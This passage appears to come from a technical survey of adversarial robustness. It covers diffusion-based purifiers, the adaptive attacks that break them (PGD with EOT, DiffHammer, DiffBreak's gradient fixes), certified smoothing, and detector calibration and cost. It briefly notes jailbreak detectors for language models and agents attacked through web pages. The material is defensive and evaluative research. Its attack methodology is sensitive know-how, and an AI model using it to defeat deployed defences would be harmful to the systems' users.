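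The test used 512 CIFAR-10 pictures and ran the attack at 8/255, with 10 draws per step and 150 steps in total. The table gives the average accuracy over passes and the share of pictures with no failure in 10 passes.

| Purifier and attack | Average over passes | No failure in 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, no attack | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| DiffPure, PGD with EOT | 52.73% | 31.05% |
| DiffPure, DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% |
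| GDMP, no attack | 93.26% | 83.79% |
| GDMP, PGD with EOT | 49.41% | 36.91% |
| GDMP, DiffHammer | 41.64% | 27.54% |

In the rows without an attack, DiffPure classifies 76.56% of pictures correctly on all ten passes, so its 22.66% under attack should be compared with that figure rather than with 91%.

Wang and colleagues also put purifiers in front of adversarially trained classifiers. One classifier had a robust accuracy of 60.0% on its own. With DiffPure in front, its average accuracy under the strongest attack was 51.75%, and only about 35% of pictures survived ten passes. Adding DiffPure to an already robust classifier may therefore make it less robust.

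### DiffBreak

Kassis and colleagues inspected the code behind earlier attacks and found several mistakes that weakened the gradients. An attack with any of these mistakes still runs, but it makes the purifier look more robust than it is.

One mistake came from a common software library for differential equations, which stores time in a slightly different number format from ordinary code. The resulting rounding differences can make a checkpointing program rerun each step at a slightly wrong time. Over DiffPure's 100 steps, these differences accumulated until the error was as large as the gradient. Another mistake was in DiffHammer's code, which computed the images with short steps and then backpropagated as if the steps had been long.

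The most damaging mistake affects guided purifiers, which use the input to steer the reverse process. In GDMP, the input affects the result through both the noisy starting picture and the guidance at every step, but earlier attacks differentiated only through the starting picture. The guidance is itself a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which standard software omits by default. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so without those derivatives the attacker has no meaningful gradient. MimicDiffusion reported robust accuracies of 92.67% and 92.26% with two classifiers. When the missing derivatives were restored and each picture was purified and classified 128 times, only 2.73% and 4.3% of pictures were classified correctly every time. Under a majority vote, the figures were 25.78% and 27.73%.

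Kassis and colleagues then tested DiffPure and GDMP with AutoAttack for up to 100 steps. They used 10 passes at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 8 passes at 4/255 for ImageNet, with 256 images from each dataset.

| Purifier | Dataset and classifier | Clean accuracy, one pass | No pass fails | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 89.06% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 91.80% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
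| DiffPure | ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 74.22% | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| DiffPure | ImageNet, DeiT-S | 73.63% | 21.09% | 32.81% |
| GDMP | ImageNet, DeiT-S | 69.14% | 20.70% | 32.83% |

With 128 votes instead of 10, DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 47.72% and GDMP's to 32.81%, even though the attacker also averaged over 128 draws. Kassis and colleagues recommend 10 votes as a practical default and 64 to 128 where security matters more than speed.

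These results also bear on Wang and colleagues' theory that averaging holds attackers back. With the gradient mistakes fixed, DiffHammer's weighting made almost no difference to DiffPure under voting (38.28% with it, 39.45% without) and clearly hurt the attack on GDMP (25.39% with it, 16.8% without). But it lowered the share of pictures that survived ten passes through DiffPure from 17.19% to 10.16%. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance. A gap of 18 pictures out of 256 seems a little large for that, so selective attacks may still help an attacker who needs only one success.

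The 17.19% probably underestimates accuracy over ten new random passes through the purifier. The attack checked ten passes after every step and stopped at the first failure, so an image could face up to 1,000 passes. A failure on the attacker's private copy of the purifier doesn't guarantee another in the defender's next ten passes. Du and colleagues criticize scoring by the first failure for this reason, and recommend saving the finished image and testing it separately on many new passes.

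Voting has the same problem when each vote uses few copies. If a picture fails on 30% of passes, one vote over ten copies is wrong 4.7% of the time, but at least one of 100 such votes is wrong 99% of the time. This hardly matters with 128 copies per vote, which may partly explain why the larger vote looked more robust.

Kassis and colleagues ran another test that avoids most of this bias. They attacked each picture for 20 steps and then put the finished picture through 20 passes. With the same CIFAR-10 classifier, 35.16% of pictures survived all 20 passes through DiffPure and 8.59% survived GDMP, which does badly in both tests. The shorter attack was weaker, so the true share for DiffPure under a handful of retries is probably between 17% and 35%.

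Du and colleagues applied their own method to DiffPure by averaging the classifier's scores over 50 new purification passes for each finished adversarial image. Robust accuracy was 42.75%, slightly below the 45.69% for one pass. Averaging or voting therefore seems to protect against retries without lowering an attacker's chance of success on the first try.

Finally, Kassis and colleagues tried an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes to the picture. Under majority voting, it left DiffPure and GDMP with robust accuracies of 0% to 3.13% on both datasets. The attack limits its changes by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm, so the result doesn't refute a claim of robustness at 8/255, but it shows that purifiers can fail against changes that such a claim doesn't cover.

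### Whether the attack steers the purifier

There are now two competing explanations for these numbers. Liu and colleagues argue that randomness protects a diffusion purifier by hiding the most damaging direction from the attacker, while Kassis and colleagues argue that an attacker with correct gradients takes control of the purifier itself.

Their argument starts from the assumption behind DiffPure, that the reverse process returns natural pictures whatever the input. This would be true if the score network always gave the right direction. But the score network is a neural network and its answers depend on the input, so an attacker can mislead it just as one can mislead a classifier. The proof rests on an equality:

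$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim P_x}\,[L(g(\hat{x}), c)] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\big[\nabla_x L(g(p_z(x)), c)\big].$$

Here $P_x$ is the distribution of images that the purifier produces from the input $x$, and $z$ stands for all of its random numbers. On the left side, the classifier is fixed and $x$ affects only which images the purifier produces. The right side is the average that EOT estimates. An ordinary PGD attack with EOT therefore already pushes the purifier towards images that the classifier gets wrong, without any special loss or trick.

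The equality is correct for smooth networks, but it gives only the direction in which an attacker can move the purifier's output, not how far. It would also hold for a purifier whose output an attacker could hardly change with perturbations within 8/255. Kassis and colleagues also describe the attacker as optimising the score network's weights, but the weights stay fixed, and the description only expresses that the network's outputs depend on the input.

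The measurements suggest that both accounts are partly right. A majority vote over 128 passes through DiffPure was correct for 92.19% of clean pictures and 47.72% of attacked ones. So for about 44% of pictures, the attack made most passes fail at once, as steering would predict. Only 17.58% of attacked pictures were classified correctly on every pass. For another 30% or so, the attack broke some passes but not most, so voting over the random passes still gave the right answer.

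Liu and colleagues ran tests with an attacker who knows the random numbers, but the results are inconclusive because such an attacker can also steer the purifier much more precisely.

### How newer purifiers have fared

Papers from 2026 vary in how rigorously they test purifiers. To test NADD, Nguyen and colleagues followed Lee and Kim's advice and used 20 draws per gradient. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses AutoAttack with full gradients to allow comparison with adversarial training, but acknowledges evidence that PGD with EOT is more effective. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses BPDA with EOT because full gradients take too much computation. Its result needs a second test, because the measured robustness of DiffPure and GDMP fell substantially when testers stopped using BPDA.

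*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers for AI agents that read web-shop pages. It scores each attack on fresh noise, as Du and colleagues recommend. On 60 pages, an attacker who knew about a JPEG filter reduced accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3%. The attack on random purifiers, however, used only two draws per step.

In the most direct response to DiffBreak, Wesego and Rooshenas ran its low-frequency attack against TARO. They tested a version of TARO that also includes a model of typical perturbations, trained on adversarial examples. It kept a robust accuracy of 90.10%, while a version of DiffPure fell to zero under the same attack. The test covered only 64 images, and that sample size alone leaves an uncertainty of about 7 percentage points either way.

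Wesego and Rooshenas's other results show how much an approximate attack can overstate robustness. Without the extra model, TARO's main figure at 8/255 is 88.27%, measured against 20 steps of PGD with a one-step approximation of the gradient. When they ran AutoAttack through the whole purifier on 128 pictures, the figure was 71.09% without the extra model and 87.50% with it.

If that number is right, an ordinary classifier with a purifier in front beats the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench by about 14 points and comes close to the 90% that three people scored on attacked images. Wesego and Rooshenas took more care than most and checked that their design wasn't blocking gradients. But AutoAttack was the weaker attack in Lee and Kim's tests of random purifiers, and MimicDiffusion's 92% looked just as impressive before anyone outside the team attacked it. The result needs an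 independent test using PGD with exact gradients and many random draws.

Such a test takes a lot of computing time. With 128 draws, Kassis and colleagues needed about 53 seconds on an A100 GPU for each attack step on a CIFAR-10 image. A hundred steps take nearly an hour and a half, so testing 256 images could occupy one GPU for up to 16 days. Researchers therefore usually use small test sets, which makes the results less precise. With 256 images, a robust accuracy near 40% is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way.

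### Proving robustness with random noise

Randomised smoothing replaces the search for a strong attack with a proof that no attack within a certain $L_2$ distance can succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described it for classifiers in 2019, and Carlini and colleagues applied it to diffusion models in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023). The system works much like DiffPure with a vote:

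1. Make many copies of the input and add independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each one.
2. Remove the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, and classify the result.
3. Return the most common label.

If the winning label has a probability of at least $p$ on each noisy copy, with $p$ above one half, then no perturbation with an $L_2$ size smaller than

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

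can change the winner. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.32. With $p = 0.99$ it is 0.58.

The formula comes from the case where a flat boundary separates the correct label from all the others. If noisy copies of an image land on the correct side 90% of the time, the image is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise away from the boundary, and the attacker has to move it that far before the correct label loses its majority. The proof shows that no other shape of boundary is worse for the defender. It makes no assumptions about the diffusion model or the classifier, so hidden gradients can't inflate the result.

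The defender never knows $p$ exactly and has to estimate it from a limited number of copies. Suppose every copy gets the same label, which is the best possible outcome. To be 99.9% confident, the defender may assume only that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$ after $n$ copies. For $\sigma = 0.25$, this gives:

| Copies, all with the same label | Lower limit for $p$ | Certified $L_2$ radius | Equivalent $L_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10 |
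|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 | 1.7/255 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 2.8/255 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 | 3.7/255 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 | 4.4/255 |

The last column gives the largest change per value that fits within the radius when the attacker changes all 3,072 values. Even when 100,000 copies all agree, this change is below the usual 8/255, which would need a radius of 1.74. The same radius allows a much smaller change per value on larger pictures. A radius of 0.5 covers an $L_\infty$ budget of 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10, but only about 0.33/255 on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

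More noise increases the radius for a given $p$, but it destroys detail, so $p$ falls and the system misclassifies more clean pictures. A noise level of 0.25 is already higher than DiffPure's, which is about 0.17 on this scale.

Using a single denoising step per copy keeps the computation manageable. Based on Kassis and colleagues' measurements, processing 10,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 picture on an A100 would take about 20 seconds, and 100,000 would take three and a half minutes, if time is proportional to the number of steps. They consider certification too computationally demanding for practical use and its perturbation budgets too small. That seems right for a camera or a busy upload filter, but perhaps not for a system that makes a few valuable decisions a day.

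Certified accuracy, the share of pictures that get the right label with a large enough certified radius, is a lower limit on robust accuracy. Accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit, so a certified system can score lower and still be the safer choice. In Tramèr's comparison, the best certified CIFAR-10 classifier had about half the robust accuracy of the best uncertified one at 4/255. A certificate also covers only changes inside its radius, and the low-frequency attack that defeated DiffPure can make larger ones.

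## Setting the alarm threshold and counting a detector's cost

A detector's score limits how well it can separate attacks from clean inputs, and the threshold on that score sets how many clean inputs it flags. Because clean inputs usually far outnumber attacks, nearly all of a detector's alarms can be false in use, even if its published results are impressive.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and AUROC

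At a given threshold, the detection rate $d$ is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate $\alpha$ is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only the adversarial inputs that fool the classifier, which is sensible because the others do no harm. Some papers count every attacked input, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

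A detection rate, like system robust accuracy, means little without the false alarm rate. On CIFAR-10, the SFAD detector tested by Aldahdooh and colleagues flagged 10.9% of clean pictures and 10.95% of those from one PGD attack, so it did no better than flagging at random. The eight detectors they tested had average false alarm rates from 0.8% to 10.9% on this dataset, so detection rates alone aren't enough to rank them.

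AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. As the threshold falls, the pair $(\alpha, d)$ traces a curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and AUROC is the area under it. This area equals the chance that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one.

Two detectors can have the same AUROC and behave very differently at low false alarm rates. Suppose detector A scores 80 of 100 attacks higher than every clean picture, and 25% of clean pictures outscore each of the other 20. With detector B, 2% of clean pictures outscore each of 50 attacks, and 8% outscore each of the other 50. For both detectors, an average of 5% of clean pictures outscore an attack, so both have an AUROC of 0.95.

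| False alarm rate | Attacks that A detects | Attacks that B detects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0% |
| 5% | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 80% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% |

A high AUROC does give a limited guarantee. If a detector misses an attack at false alarm rate $\alpha$, at least a share $\alpha$ of clean inputs must outscore that attack. The miss rate therefore satisfies

$$1 - d \;\leq\; \frac{1 - \text{AUROC}}{\alpha}.$$

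A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can miss up to 20% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate, and can miss all of them at 1%. The same bound can be used to check published results. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 99.99% against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, so its detector should miss at most 0.2% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. Elsewhere the paper reports that it misses 11%, so the two results can't come from the same set of scores.

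The same problem affects detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model produce content it would otherwise refuse. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found that some detectors with a high AUROC caught few attacks of a particular type at a low false alarm rate. It recommends reporting the detection rate for each type of attack at stated low false alarm rates, with AUROC as a supplement.

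### Why most alarms are false

Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are attacks. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\,\alpha}.$$

Suppose a detector flags 95% of attacks and 5% of clean inputs, and one in every 1,000 inputs is an attack. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean inputs. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, less than 2%, are for attacks.

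| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 1% | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 41% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 90% |

When attacks are rare, the share of a detector's alarms that are real depends much more on its false alarm rate than on how many attacks it catches. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network with a million log entries a day and two break-ins, each affecting ten entries. Even if the software caught every break-in, it would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

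Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all. He mentioned security lore that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during the day, when staff are used to it going off for no reason. More than two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complained that the field still had no clear idea what counts as a low false alarm rate.

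When attacks are rare, the formula implies that at least half the alarms are real only if the false alarm rate is no higher than about $\pi d$, the share of all inputs that are detected attacks. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, that limit is roughly 0.1%, far below the 5% common in research papers.

A detector whose alarms are mostly false may still be useful if the next step is automatic and needs few resources. At a 5% false alarm rate, it can send about 5% of inputs to a slow purifier and let the other 95% through without the delay. If a person has to review every alarm, the same threshold is probably unworkable.

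### Choosing the threshold

The best threshold depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each kind of error does. Yun and colleagues measured this trade-off for their detector and a CIFAR-10 classifier, using FGSM attacks at 8/255 that targeted only the classifier. System clean accuracy is the share of clean pictures that the system neither flags nor misclassifies, and system robust accuracy is calculated over all attacked pictures.

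| False alarm rate | System clean accuracy | System robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.77% | 71.43% |
| 5% | 88.53% | 91.54% |
| 10% | 84.60% | 97.26% |

If all errors are equally bad, the 1% threshold is better than the 5% one as long as fewer than about 14% of inputs are attacks. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, the 5% threshold is better only if a successful attack does at least 160 times as much harm as losing a correct answer on a clean picture. That ratio is plausible for a bank that reads cheques but not for an app that sorts holiday photos.

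The defender often doesn't know how common attacks are, and an attacker can change the rate suddenly. Yun and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the threshold with the highest product of the two accuracies, because overall accuracy can never fall below that product. In the table, that is the 10% threshold. But overall accuracy lies between the two accuracies, so the worst case is the lower one. By that measure the 5% threshold is better, with a worst case of 88.53% against 84.60% for the 10% threshold.

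An attacker who knows about the detector would lower the values in the right-hand column, so the threshold is best tuned under a strong adaptive attack, as is a purifier's noise level.

### Calibrating on clean inputs

Setting a threshold for a target false alarm rate requires only clean inputs:

1. Finish building the detector, so that its scores no longer change.
2. Compute scores for $n$ clean inputs that played no part in building it.
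3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.

4. Flag any later input that scores strictly higher.

With 999 clean inputs and a target of 5%, $k$ is 950. If a future clean input comes from the same source as these 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. The detector flags it only if its score is among the top 50, which has a 5% chance. Ties can only lower this chance.

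If $k$ is larger than $n$, no score has that rank and the detector can never flag anything. A target of 5% therefore needs at least 19 clean inputs, 1% needs 99, and 0.1% needs 999.

The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. A threshold calibrated on any one of them can have a higher false alarm rate, especially if the set is small. Yun and colleagues repeatedly calibrated their detector on random subsets of clean CIFAR-10 images. About one threshold in twenty had a false alarm rate above 8.3% with 100 images and above 6.2% with 1,000.

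A stricter rule limits the chance of overshooting to a chosen level $\delta$. Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, use the lowest rank $k$ for which

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} (1-\alpha)^i \alpha^{n-i} \;\leq\; \delta.$$

The sum is the probability that the threshold is too low, which happens when at least $k$ of the $n$ calibration scores fall in the lowest fraction $1-\alpha$ of all clean scores. With 999 inputs, a target false alarm rate of 5% and $\delta$ = 5%, the rank rises from 950 to 961. This lowers the average false alarm rate to 3.9%, but the detector misses some additional attacks. For a target of 0.1% and the same $\delta$, this rule needs at least 2,995 clean inputs.

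Wan and Yang calibrated eight detectors protecting CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, using 50,000 clean ImageNet pictures and a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%. All eight met the target, raising between 27 and 99 false alarms on 100,000 further pictures. Their detection rates against a 40-step PGD attack still ranged from 14% to nearly 100%, because calibration controls false alarms without making a detector better at separating attacks from clean pictures.

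Checking a low false alarm rate takes a large test set. If a detector raises no alarms on 2,000 clean pictures, its true rate could still be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence.

### When the clean inputs change

The calibration rule relies on future clean inputs resembling the calibration set. Yun and colleagues tested it both when this holds and when it doesn't. They used 40,000 clean CIFAR-10 images to train the detector, 5,000 to put its two component scores on a common scale, 5,000 to set the threshold and 5,000 to test it. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector flagged 279 of the test images, or 5.58%. With only 5,000 images each for setting the threshold and testing it, a gap of this size could easily be chance.

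They then altered the clean pictures in five ways without attacking them. "Recalibrated" means they used pictures with the same alteration to set a new threshold and left the rest of the detector unchanged.

| Change to clean pictures | False alarms, original threshold | False alarms, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
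| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |
| Random noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |

A new camera or a website that shrinks its uploads could cause shifts like the last two. Changes in how people write cause the same problem for jailbreak detectors. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated one detector to a 5% false-alarm rate on a curated set of instructions, but it flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model.

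Recalibration corrects the false alarm rate but may lower the detection rate. Wan and Yang calibrated the GeoLID detector on ImageNet photographs for a 0.5% false alarm rate, then ran it on satellite images. It caught 84% of attacks but flagged 57% of clean images. After they recalibrated it on 3,000 satellite images, it flagged only 0.2% of clean images but caught 29% of attacks. A defender who recalibrates therefore has to measure the detection rate again.

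The calibration set should also cover the full range of harmless variation. In a related experiment, Yun and colleagues scored each picture by comparing it with its original, which a real detector wouldn't have. When they calibrated only on cropped pictures, the false alarm rate was 5% for other cropped pictures but 27% for mirrored ones and 22% for noisy ones. Calibrating on a mixture of all three brought every rate to between 4% and 6%.

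*ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies this kind of calibration to phishing and spam filters, gives an upper limit of $\alpha + \varepsilon$ on the false alarm rate after any shift in the clean inputs. Here $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between the old and new clean inputs, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two populations. The limit is high when the shift is large. For the pixelated pictures, $\varepsilon$ must have been at least 0.74.

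Monitoring can warn of a shift but doesn't restore the guarantee. When attacks are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so a sudden rise usually means the clean inputs have changed. It can also mean an attack has begun, so someone has to look at a sample of flagged inputs to find out which.

Automatically recalibrating the threshold on recent inputs is risky for the same reason. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and the target false alarm rate is 0.1%, attacks alone can fill the top 0.1% of scores. The new threshold then falls among the attacks' scores, and the detector misses many attacks.

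### What a detector costs

| Cost | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Computation | Arithmetic operations per input, including extra runs of the classifier |
| Added parameters | Number of weights, in total and relative to the classifier |
| Memory | Peak use while the detector runs |
| Delay | Time from input to decision, with and without the detector |
| Reference data | Storage for saved examples, and the time to search them |
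| Preparation | Training, any adversarial examples it needs, calibration, and how often to repeat them |
| False alarms | Flagged clean inputs per day, times the cost of handling one |

No single measure of a detector's size or computation can replace the others. In a comparison by Yun and colleagues, one detector had less than a third as many parameters as another but needed about 70% more operations. Figures given relative to the classifier also depend on which classifier is used. A detector that relies on an extra network with 25.6 million parameters adds about 3 times as many parameters as one classifier they considered, and 31 times as many as another.

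Reference data can take up more space than the detector itself. A detector that stores 1,024 numbers for each of 40,000 reference pictures, at 4 bytes per number, needs about 164 megabytes for them. A table of links between all pairs of pictures adds 6.4 gigabytes.

False alarms may cost more than everything else combined. A service that checks a million pictures a day at a 5% false alarm rate flags about 50,000 clean ones. If a person needs 30 seconds to review each, that is 417 hours of work a day, or 52 people on eight-hour shifts. At a 0.1% rate, one person could nearly do it in a shift. By comparison, Wan and Yang's detector adds 2.62 milliseconds per picture, or 44 minutes of processor time for the whole million.

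Published delays are as hard to compare for detectors as for purifiers. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) timed four detectors on a server with Titan V graphics processors in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*. One took 1.8 milliseconds per input with a small digit-recognition network, but about 200 milliseconds with a larger face-recognition network that takes only 7 or 8 milliseconds to run by itself. Another, which runs each input through altered copies of the classifier, took 230 to 437 milliseconds. These times exclude preparation, such as making the 100 altered copies.

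The 200 milliseconds are about 76 times the delay that Wan and Yang measured, but the two delays aren't directly comparable. Wan and Yang used a newer processor (an RTX A6000) and a different classifier, and their detector reuses values that the classifier has already computed.

Batch size can distort the comparison just as much. A graphics processor handles many inputs at once, so dividing the total time by the number of inputs gives a figure lower than the time a single input takes. Kassis and colleagues' time for 128 copies in DiffPure works out at 0.21 seconds per copy, yet one copy run alone took more than 5 seconds. The time per copy is the right measure for a service that works through a backlog overnight, but for a camera that has to react to each frame, the right measure is the delay for a batch of one.

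A fair comparison runs both detectors on the same machine, with the same classifier, batch size and number format, and also times the classifier alone. The timer should stop only when the GPU has finished, because many programs send it work and continue before the result is ready. For a system with a deadline, the time taken on the slowest 1% of inputs matters more than the average time.

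## Detectors that read the classifier's internal features

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, and researchers call the new numbers activations or features. An attacked picture can look like an ordinary truck to a person and still produce activations that clean pictures rarely produce, because a standard attack is designed only to cause a wrong label, not to keep the activations normal. Feature-based detectors measure how unusual the activations are. They don't alter the picture that the classifier labels, but they need access to the classifier's activations, which a company that rents a classifier usually lacks.

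*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) describes three places where the activations of an attacked truck image can lie when the classifier labels it "ship". They may be far from the activations of real ships, in which case measuring the distance is enough to detect the attack. They may also be close to those of real ships, either near the boundary between the two labels or in a pocket well past it. Distance alone can miss both of these cases.

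### Kernel density and dropout uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues therefore combine a distance score with an uncertainty score. The distance score uses the last hidden layer, the final list of features before the classifier computes its label scores. If $\phi(x)$ is that list for the picture $x$, and the classifier labels $x$ as $t$, the kernel density is

$$K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

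where $X_t$ contains the training pictures of class $t$. A training picture at distance $\sigma$ adds 0.37 to the sum, and one at distance $3\sigma$ adds only 0.0001, so the score roughly counts the training pictures of the returned class that lie nearby. A low density is suspicious. The bandwidth $\sigma$ needs tuning. If it is too small, clean pictures fall into gaps between the training pictures, and if it is too large, the gaps that should give an attack away disappear.

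The uncertainty score relies on dropout, a training method that switches off random units in the network. Feinman and colleagues leave it on after training, run the picture through the network $T = 50$ times and measure how much the output probabilities $\hat{y}_i$ vary around their average $\bar{y}$:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat{y}_i^{\top}\hat{y}_i \;-\; \bar{y}^{\top}\bar{y}.$$

$U$ is 0 if every run gives the same probabilities, and 0.5 if half the runs return "ship" with certainty and the other half "truck". The score works only with networks that use dropout, a restriction that *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, describes as drastic.

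A logistic regression, a simple model that weights its inputs and adds them up, combines the two scores. Feinman and colleagues describe their method as oblivious to the attack. Neither score uses adversarial examples, but the logistic regression is trained on attacked versions of the training pictures.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argue that density can miss an attack because it ignores how the neighbours are arranged. Their alternative, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Among points spread along a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface it quadruples the number, and in $m$ dimensions it multiplies it by $2^m$. Counting neighbours at two distances therefore gives the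 dimension.

Clean pictures of one class should lie on a surface of fairly low dimension. An attacker can change every pixel, so an attacked picture tends to leave that surface, and its neighbours come from several classes at once. Together they spread in more directions, which raises the estimate. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

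$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Suppose a clean picture has five neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The logarithms of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 average −0.65, so the LID is about 1.5. An attacked picture might have neighbours at 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4. The corresponding logarithms average −0.13, so the LID is about 7.7. The average distance is 3 for both pictures, so a detector based on it couldn't distinguish them.

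The full procedure is as follows:

1. Take a random batch of 100 clean training pictures. Make an attacked copy of each, and a copy with random noise of the same size.
2. At every layer, estimate the LID of each picture from its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in the clean batch.
3. Train a logistic regression on these estimates, one per layer, to separate attacked pictures from clean and noisy ones.
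4. For a new input, estimate its LID at every layer against a batch of clean training pictures, and apply the logistic regression.

The noisy copies teach the detector not to flag harmless noise. Feinman and colleagues use them in the same way.

For Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, step 4 gives 26 numbers per input. When layers were used one at a time, the convolutional layers, which make up the first two-thirds of the network, barely separated attacked images from the others. The final layer separated them best.

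### Mahalanobis distance to class means

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replace the stored training pictures with a summary. For each class $c$, they compute the average feature list $\mu_c$. They also compute a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how features vary around their class average and is the same for all classes. The confidence score is

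$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c),$$

where $f(x)$ is the input's feature list. This is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, which measures each shift relative to the normal variation in its direction. If clean features vary by about 5 units in one direction and 0.5 in another, a shift of 2 units adds 0.16 to the squared distance along the wide direction and 16 along the narrow one. Ordinary distance, which kernel density and LID both use, would treat the two shifts as equal.

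Lee and colleagues justify the score with a known result. If every class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the ideal classifier has the same form as a neural network's last layer. But a network with such a layer needn't have Gaussian features. Lee and colleagues provide better support with an experiment in which labelling each picture by its nearest class average was as accurate as the network itself.

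They add two refinements. Before scoring, the detector nudges the picture in the direction that raises its confidence, a kind of FGSM in reverse:

$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x M(x)).$$

It also computes a score at every layer and adds the scores using weights from a logistic regression. Both refinements help a lot on the related task of flagging pictures from a different dataset. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and photographs of house numbers, the plain score flagged 54.5% of the photographs at a 5% false alarm rate, and the refined score flagged 96.4%.

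With 512 features and ten classes, the class averages and the covariance matrix take up about 267,000 numbers per layer, while kernel density estimation requires storing 25.6 million numbers to cover 50,000 training images with the same features.

*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) extended the method to classes whose features vary in different ways. It calculates an input's distance to each class with that class's own covariance matrix and uses the smallest distance as the score. To limit the influence of corrupted training data, the estimate uses only the most tightly clustered part of the clean set, often 75% of it. A second version discards individual feature values instead of whole images. The same procedure also detects machine-written text, false statements by language models and hidden watermarks.

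Plain Mahalanobis distance should still do better when the classes vary in similar ways and each has few clean pictures. A covariance matrix for 512 features contains 131,328 distinct numbers. On CIFAR-10, a shared matrix can be estimated from all 50,000 training pictures, but a separate matrix for each class can use only 5,000, or 3,750 after trimming. Zhang and colleagues reduce this shortage of data by estimating the matrices jointly, with a part that all classes share. If the clean set contains no corrupted pictures, trimming discards useful data without any benefit.

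### Comparing an input with its neighbours

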